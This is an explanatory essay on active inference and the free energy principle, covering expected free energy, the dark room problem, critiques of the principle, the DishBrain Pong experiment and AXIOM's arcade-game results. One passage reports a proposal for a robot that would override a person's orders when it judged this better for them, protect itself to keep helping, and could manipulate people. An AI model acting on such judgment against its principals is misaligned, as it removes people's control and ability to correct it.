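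Whether an agent chooses to consult the cue first depends on the kind of plan it scores. Standard agents score fixed lists of actions, such as "consult the cue, then open the left box". Agents that use sophisticated inference, a later design, score branching plans, such as "consult the cue, then open the box it indicates".

| Plan | Chance of food | G | Looking wins if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
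| Rest, then open left | 50% | 0.51 | |
| Perfect cue, then open left regardless | 50% | −0.18 + k | 0.69 |
| 75% cue, then open left regardless | 50% | 0.38 + k | 0.13 |
| Perfect cue, then follow it | 100% | −0.59 + k | 1.10 |
| 75% cue, then follow it | 75% | −0.04 + k | 0.55 |

A fixed list finds food half the time however good the cue is, so the only reason to look is the information itself. (The agent will do better than the list predicts, because it makes a new plan after seeing the cue.)

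In the branching plans, the information bonus doesn't affect the decision. Opening a box reveals the food's location anyway, so the agent learns 0.69 nats under every plan. The branching agent looks first because this makes food more likely, just as a reward maximiser would. This is harder to see in the score for fixed lists, which counts the same 0.69 nats twice for a perfect cue because it adds up the information at each step as if the earlier steps hadn't happened. An agent that didn't care about food would still accept a penalty of up to 0.69 nats to see the cue when scoring fixed lists, but would accept no penalty when scoring branching plans.

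*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also criticises the standard score for leaving out how later actions would depend on what the agent sees. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. In a simple maze with a perfect cue and no randomness, agents that scored fixed lists of actions and agents that used sophisticated inference always consulted the cue and found the reward. In a harder maze, where moves could fail and a safe exit gave a third of the full reward, the agent that scored fixed lists consulted the cue in 66% of episodes and reached the goal in 61%. The agent that used sophisticated inference always consulted the cue and reached the goal in 94% of episodes.

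### Why not sit in a dark room?

If agents minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but they don't. This is the dark room problem, perhaps the best-known objection to free energy as an account of behaviour. An agent in an empty cupboard can predict exactly what it will see, so its expected surprise is zero, while opening one of the boxes has an expected surprise of 0.69 nats.

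The usual reply is that surprise depends on the model. An animal's model includes being fed and warm, so starving in a cupboard would produce bodily signals that are very improbable under the model. In expected free energy, the target assigns low probability to going without food. The cupboard certainly contains no food and teaches the agent nothing, so it scores 2.30 nats, against 0.51 for opening a box. Curiosity also favors the box. An agent that didn't care about food would score the cupboard at 0.69 and a box at zero, because the box would teach it something. Once it knew where the food was, the two would score the same.

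This reply succeeds, but it depends almost entirely on the target. If we change the target to a 10% chance of food, the cupboard scores 0.11 and the agent chooses it. The formula doesn't rule out dark rooms, so a designer or evolution has to supply preferences that dark rooms don't satisfy.

### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

The name suggests that expected free energy is just variational free energy averaged over observations that haven't happened yet. The usual argument for it is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument needs a definition of future free energy, and that there is a more natural one:

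free energy of the future = average of [log q(z | x) − log p*(x, z)]

expected free energy = average of [log q(z | π) − log p*(x, z)]

The free energy of the future, like F, uses the agent's belief after the observation, while expected free energy uses its belief before the observation. The two differ by exactly the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the term that makes these agents curious is there "by construction" and doesn't come from variational inference.

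Like F, their alternative is an upper bound on surprise, here measured under the target. Expected free energy, G, is normally a lower bound. For opening a box, the surprise under the target is 1.20 nats and G is 0.51, so a plan can improve its score by widening the gap between G and the surprise it is supposed to track.

Millidge and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration because information gain appears as a cost when they split it into accuracy and complexity. If the agent's inference is exact and the target uses the same posterior, the free energy of the future reduces to the average of −log p*(x). An agent that scored fixed lists of actions would then have no reason to consult the cue, and no reason to avoid it except the effort.

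One proposal is to choose actions that minimise the divergence between an accurate model's predictions and those of a copy biased towards the outcomes the agent prefers. This objective keeps the term that rewards gaining information, and it becomes ordinary free energy once the observation has arrived, so it covers both perception and planning. With exact inference, it equals the expected free energy, G, without the ambiguity term, so an agent that uses it has no particular reason to avoid places where observations are noisy.

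Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and looked for firmer foundations. Champion and colleagues write that researchers now recognise the two free energies as very different, and discuss a 2023 derivation by Friston and others that connects them only for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, observations reveal the state almost perfectly, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston's group keeps the term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous surroundings.

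Nuijten and colleagues derive expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the model. These priors make a plan more probable if it leads to varied states, clear observations and new knowledge about the model's parameters. In the simple maze, agents with these priors consulted the cue in all 200 episodes, and agents without them never did. However, the researchers chose the priors so that the result would be expected free energy, and defined them using the same beliefs that the agent is optimising. They therefore still add curiosity themselves, but to the model instead of the objective.

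*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) describes an agent that minimises a standard kind of free energy, subject to the requirement that its future observations carry at least a set amount of information. The strength of that requirement determines how much weight information gets, and expected free energy corresponds to one particular weight.

Expected free energy can still be a useful objective, since an information bonus can help whatever its origin, as Millidge and colleagues acknowledge. But their result refutes the claim that minimising free energy is enough to make an agent curious.

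### When neural networks estimate the score

In large problems, neural networks have to estimate the terms of the expected free energy, G, and a bad estimate can reverse the effect of the information term. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built an agent from a variational autoencoder, a network that predicts the next hidden state, and a critic that scores actions. They trained one version to minimise G and another to maximise reward, on a task of moving a simple shape around an image. The version trained on reward solved the task, while the version trained on G almost always chose the action "down".

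The information term in the agent's score compared the hidden state the agent predicted with the one its encoder inferred from the next image, and the score improved when they agreed. Repeating one action made the agent expert at predicting that action's results. "Down" was the best action to repeat because it earned zero reward on average, while the others lost reward. The researchers also showed in simulation that the information term could favour losing information.

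True information gain can't be negative, so the estimate must be wrong. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* recommends computing the beliefs before and after the observation from the same forecast, which avoids the problem in theory. Another deep agent, by Fountas and colleagues, did solve the shape task, but Champion and colleagues question two independence assumptions behind its score. They consider the right form of the information term for deep agents an open question.

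### Wanting, expecting and learning from mistakes

Byrnes (2023) objects in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. This seems to be a problem for a theory that, as Mann and colleagues noted, uses one probability distribution to represent both wants and expectations. For example, if the agent really believed that it would find food 90% of the time, it would have little reason to consult the cue.

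The best reply is to use separate distributions for the forecast and the target, as Champion and colleagues do. They criticise older papers for using the same symbol for an agent's preferences and its model's predictions. Our agent forecasts food with a probability of 50% and has a target of 90%, so it wants food more than it expects it. But this reply gives up much of what was distinctive about the theory, because the target isn't a prediction in any ordinary sense and log p*(x) functions as a reward.

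The other objection is that perception and action get different feedback. After a wrong prediction, the agent observes what it should have predicted, but after a bad action, it doesn't observe which action would have been better. For example, a driver who arrives late doesn't find out how long the other road would have taken. Byrnes therefore argues that perception is a supervised learning problem, action is a reinforcement learning problem, and the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for them, even if one equation covers both.

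A model of the world can supply some of the missing feedback. In the box example, an agent that finds one box empty can infer from its model that the food is in the other, so it learns which action would have worked. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) describes an agent that alternates between fitting a world model to real experience, by minimising variational free energy, and improving its policy in imagined episodes, by minimising expected free energy. In the imagined episodes, error signals pass from later steps to earlier ones, in the same form as the reward prediction errors of reinforcement learning.

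This answers the claim that action has no error signal, but the signal is only as accurate as the world model. It also supports Byrnes's main point, because the agent learns to perceive and to act in separate phases with different algorithms.

### How does this compare with maximising reward?

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when active inference and reward maximisation agree. They turn a reward R into a target by making p*(z) proportional to e^(βR(z)), where β sets how much the agent cares about reward. If the agent can see the state of the world directly, then apart from a constant:

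G = −β × (average total reward) − (entropy of future states)

The entropy term makes the agent favour actions with varied outcomes. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1. Another leads to either of two states with equal probability, one worth 1 and the other 0.8. The second action earns less on average, 0.9, but the entropy of its outcome is 0.69 nats, so the agent prefers it whenever β is below about 6.9.

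As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world, infers hidden states exactly and plans over a finite number of steps. Even then, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it gives weight to later actions that it would never choose. Sophisticated inference also chooses the best action over longer plans, because in the large-β limit it coincides with backward induction, which works out the last decision first.

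For finite β, Milosevic and colleagues show that expected free energy belongs to a known extension of reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward gives each state a fixed value. The entropy term makes a state less valuable the more often the agent's policy visits it, which no fixed reward can represent. Their algorithm therefore solves a series of reinforcement learning problems. In each, the reward for a state is its log preference minus the log of how often the current policy reaches it. The algorithm converges on the best policy as long as the world model stays fixed. If the agent also relearns the model from its experience, changing the policy changes the data, and the problem becomes much harder to analyse.

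In planning as inference, a closely related approach, the agent assumes it has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. Millidge and colleagues note that such methods usually represent success as an extra variable, while active inference builds the agent's preferences into a biased model of the world. Even so, *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from inference-based control with partial observations.

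A planner that assumes it will succeed can be too optimistic. Suppose it must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 10 and otherwise gives nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.1. But a planner that conditions on success averages e^R instead of R, so it values the gamble as highly as a certain reward of 5.4. A correction published in 2024 restores the ordinary average.

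Nuijten and colleagues tested planning as inference with and without this correction. In the simple maze, neither version consulted the cue, and each found the reward about half the time. This comparison favours active inference, because neither version could anticipate acting on what the cue would reveal. A reward maximiser with branching plans would consult the cue first, as the box example shows. In a third task, where the agent discovered what it needed by moving around, the corrected planner did as well as active inference.

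Minimising expected free energy still differs from maximising reward when knowledge is useless. Suppose the cue's display also shows the face of an unrelated hidden coin. If the agent's model includes the coin, expected free energy assigns seeing it a value of 0.69 nats, even if the agent will never bet on it. A reward maximiser would assign it no value. This bonus for information is therefore most defensible when the designer can't foresee which knowledge will matter, though it is most wasteful in a world full of irrelevant facts.

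### Acting without a target

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible, without using a target or an information bonus. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared this approach with active inference on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores up to 15, and the agent can store 30. Food comes and goes, and the agent can tell whether a corner has any only by standing in it. The active inference agent's target gave all states equal probability, except those with no energy, which it gave a low probability.

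The active inference agent stayed beside one food source, which gave it food and reliable observations. This resembles the dark room problem, in which an agent avoids surprise by staying somewhere predictable. The maximum occupancy agent kept visiting both corners, wandering when it was well fed and heading for food when its energy fell below about 15.

Lowering the precision made the active inference agent roam more but die sooner. Its visits were as spread out as if it had divided them equally among 15 squares at low precision and two at high precision. At a setting where the two agents had comparable lifespans and made about equally random choices, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

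These results show that the objectives lead to different behaviour, but not that one is better. The maximum occupancy principle rewards something close to roaming, so its agent should score higher on that measure. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect active inference to explore more widely in a world with more to learn, since the only uncertainty in this one was in the two corners. The maximum occupancy agent also has a preference, because its designers gave it no choice of actions once its energy ran out, which makes starvation the worst possible outcome. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), which treats both approaches as maximising entropy under a constraint. On this view, the main difference is whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit.

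The comparison also produced a way to calculate expected free energy with less computation. Sophisticated inference searches a tree of possible futures, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead calculate a score in advance for every combination of position, energy and belief, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This works when there are few beliefs to cover. They rounded each belief to the nearest tenth, which gives 121 combinations of beliefs for two food sources but about 26 billion for ten.

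## Does the free energy principle say how to build an intelligent system?

Designers chose the targets and models of the world for the agents in the boxes and mazes. According to the free energy principle, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, even if nobody designed it, will behave as if it were inferring what goes on outside it, and so as if it were minimising variational free energy. Some supporters see the principle as a starting point for general AI, because it seems to describe what every intelligent system must already be doing.

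### A steady state and a boundary

In the derivation that de Vries gives for engineers, the principle rests on three assumptions:

1. The system and its surroundings change under fixed forces plus random noise.
2. Over time they settle into a steady pattern, so each combination of states z has a fixed long-run probability, p(z).
3. A boundary called a Markov blanket separates the system's internal states from the external ones.

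The blanket is made up of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones. In the coin example, the coin's face is external, the three sensor readings are the blanket, and the learner's guess is internal. A guess by majority vote matches the face 97% of the time, but someone who already knows the readings learns nothing more about the coin from the guess.

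The first two assumptions imply that, on average, the states move like this:

average movement = (Γ + Q) ∇ log p(z)

The gradient ∇ log p(z) points in the direction where log probability rises fastest. Γ is the noise strength, and Q produces circular motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose someone keeps shaking a bowl of honey with a marble in it, and the marble's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction. A spot 6 cm from the centre is 4.5 nats more surprising than the centre, and a marble that reaches it will tend to drift back. We could say that the marble minimises surprise, but it is bound to drift towards the places where we usually find it, because we found p(z) by watching it.

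The blanket makes a similar equation hold for the internal and active states alone. These states tend to move towards values that are more probable given the sensory states.

The system's internal states become beliefs only when we match each one to a probability distribution over external states. Suppose the metal coil in a thermostat turns by 3 degrees for every degree of room temperature. Dividing its angle by three gives an estimate of the temperature, which we can treat as the centre of a belief. We can then describe the coil's movements as lowering variational free energy. De Vries writes that this interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics", and that other ways of matching states to beliefs are possible, so someone building a machine has to choose one.

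The argument therefore combines several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| If the three assumptions hold, internal and active states tend towards more probable values | Mathematics |
| A particular animal or machine satisfies the assumptions | Empirical |
| Its internal states represent beliefs about its surroundings | Interpretation |
| Its mechanisms work by computing and reducing free energy | Empirical |
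| Machines designed to work this way will be more capable | Engineering hypothesis |

### Must everything that exists minimise free energy?

Friston has written that "systems that do not minimize free energy cannot exist". In *First principles in the life sciences*, Colombo and Wright (2018) reconstruct the argument for this claim in six steps. They illustrate it with a snowflake with wings, an example from Friston and Klaas Stephan. The wings could keep the snowflake at a cold altitude, and so within the temperature range it needs to survive, whereas an ordinary snowflake drifts into warm air and melts.

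One premise of the argument is that staying within such a range is equivalent to limiting the average surprise of one's sensory states. Colombo and Wright point out that this link between physiology and information theory is stipulated. Another premise is that minimising free energy is *enough* to limit surprise. The conclusion is that any system that minimises free energy will hold together. This is the converse of Friston's claim, and it leaves open whether a system could hold together in some other way.

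Improving a belief also doesn't reduce surprise itself, only the gap between free energy and surprise. A person who realises that the house is on fire has reduced that gap, but still needs to leave the house to reduce the surprise.

### Networks of agents

The most ambitious proposal for AI is a white paper by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. It defines intelligence as gathering evidence for a model of one's sensed world. Perception, learning and the choice of a model all serve this goal, at increasingly slow timescales. The paper predicts that general intelligence will come from many agents that share beliefs, since intelligent things in nature usually consist of simpler intelligent things. A brain consists of cells, for example, and a school of fish can sense a light gradient that no single fish can detect. The agents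 would need a common language for their models, and the paper proposes developing one.

The version of January 2024 sets out four stages beyond current AI:

| Stage | What is new | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Plans using beliefs, and seeks information | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans according to what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Models the minds of users and other agents | 2 years |
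| Shared | Intelligence that emerges from a network of such agents | 8 years |

("Sentient" here means responsive to sensory input, and doesn't imply consciousness.) Friston and colleagues equate the second stage with artificial general intelligence and the fourth with superintelligence. The first three dates have now passed. A more basic problem is that small agents already meet the definition of the second stage. The maze agents that used sophisticated inference planned according to what they would believe after seeing the cue, but nobody would call them generally intelligent.

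The white paper also acknowledges that active inference is "silent" on how a particular system should maximise the evidence for its model, and looks to machine learning and neuroscience for an answer. VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference, funded the work.

### Learning the structure of the world

An active-inference agent's behaviour depends entirely on its generative model, so someone has to provide a good one or find a way for the agent to learn it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the central problem. The agent it proposes would have to infer the current values of its latent variables, the parameters that relate them, and the network of causes and effects. With two coins and six sensors, for example, it would have to discover that there are two coins. It would compare networks by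 their evidence, which is accuracy minus complexity.

The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal networks, even without loops. Da Costa and colleagues suggest narrowing the search in two ways:

- **Core knowledge.** Human infants seem to be born with some understanding of objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other minds. An agent that starts with the rule that objects can't affect each other at a distance can infer that if two things do so, at least one of them is an agent.
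- **Standard building blocks.** Some blocks would represent discrete states and others continuous motion. A model of a pool table could use one simple equation for a ball rolling freely and another for each cushion, with a discrete variable that switches between them.

Some of this already works on a small scale, as in AXIOM, a system that learns simple arcade games. But none of it follows from the free energy principle. The principle doesn't determine which knowledge to build in, and infants' core knowledge is a finding of developmental psychology.

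The paper then applies the same idea to human preferences. It measures a person's well-being by the log probability of their experience under their own model, and harm by the negative of this. An AI that learned the model could choose actions that raise the person's well-being. The paper illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A robot that prefers other agents to suffer little harm might learn to obey orders, since disobeying people harms them by this measure, and to protect itself so that it can keep helping.

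The measure still treats wants and expectations as the same thing. Suppose someone with a chronic illness has learned to expect pain on 95% of days. If the AI learns that forecast, a painful day has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a pain-free day 4.3 bits, so the measure counts the pain-free day as more harmful. The AI would need to learn the person's preferences separately from their predictions, which is the hard part of the original problem.

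Da Costa and colleagues also warn that an agent that understands people well can manipulate them, and that their robot would override an order if it judged that doing so would leave the person better off. They therefore recommend limiting such an agent's power to intervene until it understands people's interests better than any human does. They add that no one has yet developed agents able to represent others with different models.

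### The case for robots

De Vries limits his argument to machines with bodies. He writes that language models already rival or exceed human experts at some work with documents and code, but a team of toddlers would probably beat the champion humanoid robots at football. Robots have to cope with deadlines, late or missing data, draining batteries, and objects that appear and disappear.

His proposed solution is reactive message passing. The program represents the model as a graph in which each node handles a few variables, and a node updates only when a message from a neighbour changes. For the coin, each sensor would send the evidence from its reading to a node for the face:

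1. The first sensor shows heads, and the belief in heads rises from 50% to 90%.
2. The second also shows heads, and the belief rises to 98.8%.
3. The third shows tails, and the belief falls back to 90%.

If a decision is due after the second message, the robot can use its current estimate of 98.8%. If the third sensor breaks, the rest of the graph still works. The same kind of computation could handle perception, planning and learning, which might simplify both software and chips. Conventional robots often use separate modules for these tasks, and the modules are hard to fit together.

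These advantages come from message passing, which works with any suitable probabilistic model. An engineer could use it for a robot's perception and still choose the robot's actions by maximising reward. De Vries also argues that active inference removes the need to design a reward function, but his agents need a distribution over preferred future states, so the designer still has to specify what the robot should achieve.

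The paper does not compare any robots, and it only sketches its football team. De Vries considers the theoretical case solid but calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". The claimed benefits have appeared in small experiments, and the best available software is not yet ready for industrial use.

### Is the principle a tautology?

Byrnes objects in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Its supporters largely agree. Da Costa and colleagues start from the observation that a system's most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a model of the world, and they call this observation a "tautology".

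A tautology can still be useful. Physicists often use Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, even though it too follows logically from its premises. Byrnes accepts this, but knows of no claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it. For example, the idea that the cortex learns from prediction errors is older than the principle and can be understood without it.

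Byrnes also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some behaviour by looking for a very simple thing that maintains itself without behaving that way. The white paper describes curiosity as an "existential imperative", but a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature for decades without curiosity. Curiosity must therefore come from further assumptions, which agrees with Millidge and colleagues' finding that the information term in expected free energy doesn't come from variational inference.

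*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the principle as a general framework. Byrnes had argued that an idea that applies equally to bacteria and human brains is a poor starting point for understanding creativity or the cortex. According to the reply, this generality is useful because we don't know what design the first general AI will have, and a general theory lets people discuss goals and agency whatever the design. This is a fair defence of the principle as a vocabulary, but it doesn't help someone decide what to build, because a theory that fits every design gives no reason to choose one over another.

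The two also disagree about control theory. Active inference can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if we connected two thermostats, one set to 18 °C and the other to 21 °C, to the same heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, the room will stay near 18 °C, and if either is enough, it will stay near 21 °C. This is obvious if we think of thermostats as switches, but much harder to see if we think of them as making predictions. The reply says that control theory works best for systems people design, and is incomplete for brains and neural networks, which develop through growth or training. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the free energy principle supplies what is missing.

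For AI, the most important of Byrnes's distinctions is between implicit and explicit prediction. A thermostat predicts the temperature implicitly, only in the sense that it tends to bring that temperature about. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, by producing a signal designed to match a future event, and it can do so for many possible situations. Flexible planning requires explicit prediction, but the free energy principle applies equally to systems that predict only implicitly.

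The reply objects that Byrnes doesn't define these terms, but it also concedes a gap between the principle and active inference. In the recent version of the principle, which describes paths through time and doesn't require a steady state, internal states carry beliefs about what is happening outside *now*. Active inference also needs beliefs about the future, including goals. The reply says the usual step from one to the other is unconvincing, and that active inference is better treated as "merely inspired by" the principle. If so, the success or failure of an active-inference robot would not be evidence for or against the principle.

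### Describing a system and explaining it

Williams (2021), in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, argues that supporters use the principle in two senses. In the descriptive sense, we can *redescribe* any self-organising system as if it minimised free energy. This may be true of everything, but it gives no information about mechanisms. In the explanatory sense, such systems keep themselves going *by means of* mechanisms that minimise free energy, which would be very informative if true but is false as a general rule.

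One counterexample is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. We know every part of this mechanism, and none of it performs Bayesian inference. Williams compares the descriptive claim to saying that animals act as if they wanted as many descendants as possible. The description can be accurate even if no animal has that aim.

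A defender can reply that nobody derives a theory of the brain from the principle alone. Predictive coding, for instance, adds assumptions about layers and normally distributed noise. Williams answers that these assumptions describe *how* a brain minimises free energy, and that the descriptive claim gives no reason to think it does so at all. Evidence that it does has to come from experiments. Williams doesn't rule out that parts of the cortex work this way, and accepts that the mathematics has produced useful theories.

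The same reasoning applies to machines. A thermostat, a chess computer and a robot that runs message passing might all fit the description, so fitting it can't be a reason to build the robot rather than one of the others.

### Maps and territories

Markov blankets come from statistics, where a blanket is a set of variables in a model that, once known, makes other variables independent. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that finding a blanket in a model doesn't show that there is a real boundary in the world. For example, our three readings form a blanket between the learner and the coin only if our model leaves nothing out. If the learner could also hear the coin land, the readings would no longer separate the two. Critics make a similar complaint about inference, saying that supporters mistake a feature of the scientist's model for a feature of the system it describes.

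Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, deny any such confusion. They distinguish two maps, the scientist's model of the system and the system's own model of its surroundings, which the scientist is trying to describe. They say the principle is a map of the things in the world that themselves act like maps. They also argue that such models are optimal, because building one is equivalent to choosing the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known constraints.

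This answers the charge of confusion by requiring very little of the system's own model. Ramstead and colleagues count anything as having a model if its states can serve as an estimate of something else. The thermostat's coil qualifies, and the white paper says that even the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are well below its melting point. Calling the model optimal adds little, since it is optimal only relative to the constraints. In the earlier loaded-die example, the highest-entropy distribution may still predict badly if the average doesn't reveal how the die is loaded. The theorem applies equally to the rock, so it doesn't guarantee the accurate, detailed internal models that engineers need in their machines.

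### Neurons that played Pong

The reply to Byrnes cites one experiment as hard to make sense of without the principle. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe DishBrain, a system in which they grew neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Friston was a co-author. According to *Playing Brains*, each array held about a million cells, which came from either mouse embryos or human stem cells.

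Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same regular signal for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid surprising input, they should learn to hit the ball.

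The main test compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the average in the last 15.

| Group | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Electrodes in fluid without cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons without information about the ball | 42 | No |
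| Computer simulation with a random paddle | 38 | No |

If each test compared the two parts of the same session, the improvements were about 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse cells and 0.9 for the human cells. These effects are statistically sizeable, but the cells still played poorly, and the researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The tests also treated sessions as independent, although the 239 sessions with neurons that could sense the ball came from only 20 cultures, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The human cells started out worse than the empty electrodes, so they had more room to improve, but by the end both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control group.

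A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals, some received silence after a hit or a miss, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing back after a miss. Only the usual signals led to significant improvement within a session. Performance did not improve significantly over the three days of testing, so the cultures showed no clear sign of retaining what they learned.

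These results suggest that feedback can change within minutes how neurons in a dish respond. They are much weaker evidence that the neurons were minimising free energy. The researchers couldn't measure free energy directly, so they used the entropy of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after the unpredictable signal, as they had predicted. But once they adjusted for how often the cells fired, it was even higher after silence, which produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues caution that the entropy of the cells' activity need not match that of the stimulation, which makes the cells' entropy a poor test of the theory.

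Ordinary trial-and-error learning is also a possible explanation, and a simpler one. Four seconds of irregular stimulation might disrupt the pattern of activity that came before a miss, while a short regular burst might strengthen the pattern that came before a hit. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the signals differed in length and frequency as well as in predictability. A fairer test would make the signals equally long, strong and frequent, then give some cultures the unpredictable signal after hits instead of misses, which should teach them to miss if the cells are avoiding surprise.

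## How have systems built on these objectives performed?

Kagan and colleagues could only infer what their neurons were minimising. A program's objective is in its code, so researchers can remove a term and measure what changes. However, they have tested few programs built on total correlation or free energy against other kinds of program. People mostly use CorEx to analyse data and predictive coding networks to classify images. The systems closest to a general learner play simple arcade games or solve visual puzzles.

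### How AXIOM models a game

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) describes an agent that learns arcade games from screen pixels. Several of the researchers work at VERSES, the company that funded the white paper on networks of agents. VERSES employs Friston as its chief scientist and sells software called Genius, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

AXIOM has no neural network. It learns by minimising variational free energy and chooses actions by minimising a form of expected free energy. Its model of a game consists of four mixture models, each of which sorts data into clusters:

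| Mixture model | What it sorts | Most clusters allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels into objects, by colour and position | 32 |
| Identity | Objects into types, by colour and shape | 32 |
| Transition | Movements into simple (linear) rules of motion | 500 |
| Recurrent | Situations, by an object's position and type, the nearest object, the action and the reward | 5,000 |

One of the test games, Bounce, is a version of Pong. The slot model finds the ball and the paddles, and the transition model has one rule for each way the ball moves. The recurrent model might contain a cluster for "ball close to a paddle", which records the rule of motion and the reward that followed. To predict the next frame, AXIOM finds the clusters that best match each object's situation, then applies the rule they predict. Objects of the same type share these clusters, so what AXIOM learns from one falling bomb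 applies to the next.

AXIOM starts with a lot of built-in knowledge. It assumes that the screen contains objects, that each object has one main colour, that objects move according to a few simple rules, and that an object's behaviour depends on what is nearest to it. It has to learn which objects there are, how they move and what happens when they meet.

### How the model grows and shrinks

For each new data point, AXIOM calculates how probable the point is under each existing cluster. If no cluster fits the point well enough, AXIOM creates a new one centred on it. Otherwise, it assigns the point to the best-fitting cluster. Suppose a ball has always moved 2 pixels to the right per frame, then bounces and moves 2 pixels to the left. The existing rule's prediction is off by 4 pixels, so AXIOM adds a second rule. It makes these updates once per frame using exact formulas, without replaying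 old frames.

If AXIOM only added clusters, it would store each event separately. After the player missed the ball in three places, for example, it would have three small clusters that predict a penalty in those places but not between them. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging similar clusters in its recurrent model. It keeps a merger if the smaller model predicts rewards and movements at least as well on data simulated from the model itself. The three misses can then become one wide cluster along the bottom of the screen, which also covers the places in between.

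AXIOM plans by simulating sequences of 32 actions. With five actions to choose from, there are about 2 × 10²² sequences, so it samples 512 and simulates each one three times. It scores each sequence by its expected free energy, which in practice is the total game reward it predicts plus a small bonus for curiosity, equal to 0.1 times the information it expects to gain about the recurrent model.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

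The researchers also designed the test, Gameworld 10k, with help from a language model. It has ten games made of plain coloured shapes, several of them modelled on classics such as Breakout and Freeway. Players gain a point for each success and lose one for each failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game from scratch, and the researchers repeated every test ten times.

AXIOM was compared with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 trains a neural model of the game and uses it to practise. The table gives the average total reward over all 10,000 steps for each agent and for two versions of AXIOM with a part removed.

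| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
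| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM equalled or beat both competitors in every game, but by their own figures it came last in Cross and Drive. It clearly beat both in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It had the highest average in Bounce and Impact, but scores there varied so much between runs that its lead over DreamerV3 is uncertain.

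BBF and DreamerV3 could learn some of these games given more time. In Hunt, BBF matched AXIOM but needed up to 100,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no progress. In Gold, both improved over 100,000 steps but did not reach the level AXIOM had reached in 10,000.

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely in two dimensions and has to apply what it learns in one place to other places. Without merging, AXIOM's scores in those games fell by about three quarters.

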